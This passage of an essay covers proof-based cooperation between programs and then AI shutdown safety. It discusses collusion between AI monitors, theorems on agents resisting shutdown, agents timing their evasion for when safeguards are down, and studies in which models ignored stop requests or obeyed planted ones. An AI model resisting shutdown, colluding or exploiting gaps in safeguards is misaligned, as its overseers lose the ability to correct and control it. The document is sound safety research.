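PrudentBot is harder to adapt. If both of its tests have the same limit on proof length, showing that it cooperates with itself would settle an open problem about whether a system can prove, in about n symbols, that no proof of at most n symbols leads to a contradiction. If the second test's proof is too long for the limit, two PrudentBots defect against each other.

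### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter route to cooperation. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains it with a group of agents, where x is the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. The lemma says:

If a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x.

Critch reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if the group provably cooperates, it does cooperate. The lemma applies to agents that cooperate whenever they can prove that the group is trustworthy. The proof takes six steps:

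1. x → (□x → x) is true by logic alone.
2. So □x → □(□x → x), because a proof of x yields a proof of anything that follows from it.
3. By assumption, □(□x → x) → x.
4. From steps 2 and 3, □x → x.
5. The system has now proved step 4, so it also proves □(□x → x).
6. From steps 3 and 5, x.

The lemma's proof uses neither the specially constructed sentence in Löb's proof nor the principle that □A implies □□A. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses the lemma to prove cooperation among three agents, and estimates that these proofs are about three times more efficient than proofs that use Löb's theorem.

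Löb's theorem still gives a quick argument that no one can exploit these agents. If an agent cooperates, the system has proved □x → x. By Löb's theorem it then proves x, so everyone else cooperates too.

Avoiding the principle □A → □□A may also help agents that reason with probabilities, because Löb's argument failed at that principle when Christiano and colleagues replaced truth with probability. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* argues that a version of the lemma holds in a probabilistic setting. This is plausible, because step 2 then needs little more than the rule that a statement is never more probable than something it implies.

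### What the programs need

Each program needs access to the other's code and a guarantee that this is the code that will run. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial part of their setup. A company could publish one program and run another, and a proof about the published program would not apply to the one that runs.

The programs' proof systems must also overlap, but they need not be identical. Two FairBots can cooperate even if their systems contradict each other, as long as both systems can prove everything that some suitable common system proves, and the common system can prove that they do.

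Computation is the biggest practical obstacle. The simplest search tries every possible string of characters, and an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10^2000 strings of just 1,000 characters. Duclaux and colleagues prove what their programs' searches would find without ever running them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept, which seems right.

Simulation can replace proof in some cases. If two programs always simulate each other, neither finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that avoid this by occasionally acting without simulating. Suppose a program cooperates outright with probability 0.1, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's action. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about ten steps on average. With three players, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones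 on average, so the simulations can multiply without end.

### Language models in place of provers

Language models can read code without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models do this. The researchers gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 percent after they scrambled every name in the code.

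They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pairing had ten runs, and in each run the agents wrote a new program ten times, after seeing the opponent's previous one. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and mostly settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

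The researchers used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, those that simply maximized their payoff took over.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used no formal verification. Their games also lasted ten rounds, so a program could reward cooperation and punish defection without reading the other program's code. The results show that models can understand and respond to each other's programs, but they don't test the kind of cooperation FairBot uses.

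*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces programs with strategies written in plain English. One player has 60 units and, after seeing the other's strategy, either splits them equally or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 judged which choice each strategy implied. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself, which required 81 decisions. Two other models agreed with 79 and 78 of them.

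The winner, Mirror, shares if and only if the other player would share with it. It scored 59.1 on a scale where each extra unit counts for less, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking.

When Mirror meets itself, both sharing and taking fit its rule. Löb's theorem shows that FairBot cooperates with itself, but Mirror's choice was left to the judge, Claude, which chose sharing. Glass describes this as "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy". Another judge could read the same words and choose taking. A judge can also misread an opponent, so Mirror lacks FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

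The players in both experiments therefore decide without using proofs. Duclaux and colleagues' players do use them, but those players are short programs, and nobody can yet prove comparable facts about a large neural network.

Their results also suggest that people may not always want such cooperation. Some safety methods rely on one AI system to report another's misbehaviour, and cooperation between them would be collusion. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs that had only partial information about each other. At one level of caution, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47 percent of a program's uncertainty about which opponent it faced. At 48 percent, every simulated population reached full cooperation. The sharp threshold depends on the answer to the open problem about proof lengths, but cooperation at high transparency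 doesn't.

### Which proofs can be reused

Proofs about self-reference are good candidates for reuse because they show how to construct something. Gödel's method can produce a sentence with almost any chosen relation to its own provability, so a designer can choose a relation that is useful. Christiano and colleagues similarly used fixed-point theorems to obtain probabilities that describe themselves almost accurately.

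But the construction also has to be something people want. Turing's proof about the halting problem constructs a program that does the opposite of a predictor's output, which has no obvious use. FairBot is a closely related construction that does have one. When it faces its copy, it does what its own proof search predicts.

Proofs that count or compare cases are usually less useful as tools. Turner and colleagues swap rewards between states to show that goals favouring survival are at least as common as goals favouring shutdown, but the swap is not a method for giving an agent a goal that favours shutdown. Thornley's theorems did guide a design, but more through their list of conditions than through the steps of their proofs.

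Comparing two programs can still help predict what an existing design will do. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot_k's code turns it into CUPOD. In Duclaux and colleagues' proof system, the same swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates. This result answered a question Critch and colleagues had left open.

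## Accepting the limit and designing for the failures that remain

FairBot's designers could welcome Löb's theorem because it gave them something they wanted. A result is harder to accept when it rules out something people want, such as a competent agent with no reason to tamper with its off-switch. Designers who accept such a result keep all the premises and give up only the expectation that nothing will fail.

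Designers who accept the limit can still work on shutdown, because the proof often shows where the failures will occur. In the toy case, an agent that values early shutdown as much as finding four facts has a reason to resist only when it could find a fifth. The designers can choose tasks that seldom have a fifth fact to find, and they can make tampering visible by keeping a record that the agent can't alter. They can also limit the harm by ensuring that an agent that stays on too long can do nothing worse than look up more facts.

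### Choosing how patient an agent should be

Some results leave designers a range of compromises. By Thornley's Third Theorem, for instance, a more patient agent will sacrifice more to influence its own shutdown. Suppose an agent finds ten facts a day for as long as it runs, and values a fact found tomorrow at γ times a fact found today. If someone is about to switch it off for good, preventing this is worth

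10γ + 10γ² + 10γ³ + … = 10γ/(1 − γ)

facts today. The value of γ also determines how long a project the agent will take on.

| γ | Most it would give up today to prevent shutdown | Longest it would wait to get two facts for one given up today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15 facts | 1 day |
| 0.9 | 90 facts | 6 days |
| 0.99 | 990 facts | 68 days |

If the job involves projects of up to six days, designers have little reason to set γ above 0.9. They then have to ensure that the agent would need to give up more than 90 facts to tamper with the button. For Thornley, the key question about impatient agents is whether people can always keep the sacrifice that large. The answer depends on the available method that requires the smallest sacrifice, so a strong lock on the button achieves little if the agent can talk its operator out of pressing it.

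Unless the agent ignores the future altogether, it would still make some sacrifice, so choosing a value of γ limits the problem without removing it. Nayebi's bound on violations over many rounds involves a similar compromise because it requires an impatient agent.

### Several safeguards at once

Designers can also combine safeguards so that one may catch what another misses, which engineers call defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025) recommend this approach for AI in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* because no single technique guarantees enough safety.

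Suppose an agent has to get past three safeguards to avoid shutdown, and each fails in 5 percent of cases. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or about 0.01 percent of cases. Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause that disables all three, such as a power cut. This cause alone makes them all fail in 1 percent of cases. Each also fails separately about 4 percent of the time, but those failures coincide in only about 0.006 percent of cases. The total is about 1 percent, 80 times the figure for independent safeguards.

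This calculation uses the beta-factor model, where beta is the share of failures that have a common cause. In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. They report that a checklist in an international safety standard gives sensors a beta between 1 and 10 percent, so a beta of one fifth is high for ordinary equipment. But even with a beta of 5 percent, the three safeguards would fail together in about 0.26 percent of cases, 20 times as often as independent ones.

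Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the total at about 1 percent. Replacing one of the three with a safeguard that doesn't share the weakness would be better, even if the replacement is less reliable. If it fails 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the total drops to about 0.12 percent. Dung and Mai therefore think researchers should often prefer techniques that fail in different conditions to techniques that fail less often. They compared seven alignment techniques and concluded that those easiest to add to current training, including training on human ratings, share almost all their failure modes. The comparison relies on theoretical argument, and they call it exploratory. They also suggest keeping some methods, such as POST, in reserve in case resistance to shutdown becomes a major problem.

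Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested two AI judges that each missed 10.5 percent of harmful actions and found that both missed the same 5.2 percent. If their errors had been independent, that overlap would have been about 1.1 percent. When a judge was paired with a set of fixed rules instead, their errors were nearly independent.

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. According to *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), common-cause failures are a significant reason safety systems become unavailable. When a deficiency at a plant makes a component fail, the NRC doesn't accept a successful test of the backup as proof that the backup couldn't have failed from the same cause.

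### Agents that choose their moment

These calculations treat failures as accidents, but an agent that wants to stay on may look for times when its safeguards are down. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that a patient attacker can wait until success is almost certain. If all three safeguards are down on 1 percent of days, an agent that acts on a random day gets past them once in a hundred tries. An agent that can tell when they are down will wait about a hundred days on average and then succeed. A patient agent loses little by waiting, which is another reason not to make an agent more patient than its job requires.

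An attacker can also switch targets. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance. If the attackers can find out in advance whether B would work, they will turn to A 40 percent of the time. The defender then saves more lives on average by dividing the defences between the two than by defending only against B, even though B is more likely to succeed. Designers who guard only the shutdown button would make the same mistake if the agent could influence the operator instead.

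Designers therefore need to know how often safeguards fail against someone who is trying to defeat them. Yang's figures don't show this, because no opponent in those tests adapted to the safeguards. It also helps if the agent can't tell when the safeguards are down, because it then has to guess and will usually be wrong. If its operators switch it off after the first failed attempt, it can't keep trying.

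### How often current models fail to stop

The best-known measurements come from an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) with maths problems and a shutdown script. Three of the 13 models resisted shutdown about nine times out of ten. A simple instruction to allow shutdown worked on two of the three but not on Grok 4. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when the researchers told it to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its resistance fell to 2 percent only when they added that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Thorstad stresses that this was a single study of a single task, and that most of the difficulty was with one model.

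Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown (*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, 2025). They ran each version of the test 1,000 times and counted a run as a failure unless the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. The model complied 7 percent of the time at first, 84 percent when they told it in advance to allow shutdown, and every time once they made clear that this mattered more than the maths.

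Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were probably unsure which instruction came first, though a drive for self-preservation might also play a part. A commenter replied that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is following the reasoning that worries theorists, since staying on helps with almost any task. The commenter also doubted that people could write an instruction against every harmful behaviour of this kind. Both views seem right, since clear instructions solved the problem here, but agents will meet situations that nobody wrote instructions for. Even a perfect score in 1,000 runs is compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3 percent, or 30 failures in 10,000 requests.

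In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of situations. They cut off a recording of an agent at work partway through, inserted a request to stop and observed how a model responded. They ran 63,000 tests, using seven models, 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, and six kinds of request at ten points in each recording. Two of the collections, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, are benchmarks for computer tasks, and the third, SWE-chat, contains real developers' sessions with AI. Before deciding, a model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator.

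Models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. On the other two, most models that failed to stop issued their next command without announcing that they would continue. An operator who watched only for explicit refusals or postponements would have missed most of the failures.

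The researchers also ran tests without the signature check. In some of these, they planted stop requests in files and query results that the agent read during its task. Stopping is a mistake in these cases because the requests don't come from the operator. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, with check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for planted requests, without check |
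|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, the models readiest to obey their operator tended to be the easiest for an impostor to stop. The check eases this tradeoff, since six of the seven models ignored fewer genuine requests when they had it. But doubts about the request still accounted for 39 percent of the failures on Terminal-Bench 2, and few of the models that had doubts used the check. In another 22 percent of failures, the model put its task first. When Kimi was told to stop because its budget was nearly exhausted, it took this as a reason to hurry and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running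 out of budget."

### What the tests show about the theorems

These results neither confirm nor refute Thornley's theorems, which apply to agents that meet certain conditions, such as having transitive preferences. Nobody has shown that these models meet them. A model that always stops may violate one of the conditions, and one that carries on may have misunderstood its instructions.

*ShutdownMod* also tests only whether a model stops when asked, whereas the First Theorem is about influencing whether anyone asks. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. Schlatter and colleagues' experiment comes closer to the theorem because models could interfere with the shutdown script. In all three studies, though, the models were pursuing tasks that someone had just given them. An agent that had acquired a goal of its own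 in training might resist more.

Designers who accept the limit can use the tests to estimate how often and where failures occur. But an estimate from one setting carries over poorly to another. Qwen failed to stop in 0.9 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified and 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2. Failure rates in real use may differ again, partly because models may behave better when they recognise a test. Other AI models that judged the transcripts rated the benchmark tests as very likely to be evaluations and were less sure about the tests based on real sessions.

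### Failures that nobody can undo

It seems reasonable to accept a coding agent that occasionally ignores a request to stop, because someone can close the program, undo the changes and improve the instructions. A critic can object that accepting failures makes sense only when people can recover from them like this. After an irreversible disaster, a careful record of how it happened may be no use to anyone. Dung and Mai note that catastrophic risks call for an extremely high level of safety.

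A defender of acceptance can reply that a proven limit holds whether or not designers accept it. An agent that satisfies the axioms will have a reason to tamper with its off-switch in some cases, and designers who deny this are unlikely to look for those cases or add a second safeguard.

This is a convincing argument for managing the limit in any agent that people build, but it doesn't show that they should build one. It also suggests limiting the harm from failures first. Designers might, for example, let an agent propose bank transfers but have the bank hold each one for a day, so that an agent that ignored a request to stop could do little permanent damage. Where designers can't limit the damage, they may need a failure rate too low for any practical number of tests to confirm. In that case, they need a way to remove the failure, or they can decide not to build the agent.
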